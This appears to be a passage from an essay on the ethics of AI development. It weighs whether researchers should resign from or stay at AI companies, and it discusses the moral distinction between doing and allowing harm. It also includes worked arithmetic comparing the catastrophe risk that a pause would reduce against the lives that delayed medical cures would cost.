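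Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up shares is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show which option carries the lower risk or how that person ranks the outcomes. A person might resign because they think the company raises the total risk, or because they refuse to take part even if the company lowers it.

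A colleague who stays can reply, as the older chemist might have replied to George, that a less cautious person will fill the vacancy. The strength of this reply depends on who the replacement would be and what the colleague could achieve by leaving. A researcher may reduce the risk more by leaving if their warnings would persuade a legislature, or by staying if they can delay an unsafe release. The reply is weaker for someone whose work mainly makes the models more capable, since even a slightly less skilled replacement would slow the company down. Evidence about how employees have affected past decisions would help, but those who stay and those who leave will more easily remember the cases that support their own choice.

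Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, rejects the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm. On this view *w* is 1, so in the original example D should build. But if D couldn't influence its rivals, it should pause, and it couldn't excuse the higher risk of building by saying that its rivals were dangerous too.

Anyone who rejects the distinction must also count deaths from diseases that AI would have cured as much as deaths that AI causes. Suppose pausing reduced the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, or 400 million expected deaths. If the pause also delayed cures that would have saved 6 million lives a year, it would have to last about 67 years before those losses cancelled the gain. If the cures would have saved 30 million a year, it would have to last about 13 years. The losses would be smaller if only one developer paused, since others could still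 find the cures.

Experiments can't refute Barnett's moral claim, but better evidence about risks and cures could change what follows from it. Someone who accepts the distinction depends less on that evidence. If D set *w* at 3, it would still pause even if building cut the rivals' contribution from 20% to nothing, because D's own 10% would score 30 if it built, while the rivals' 20% would score only 20 if it paused.
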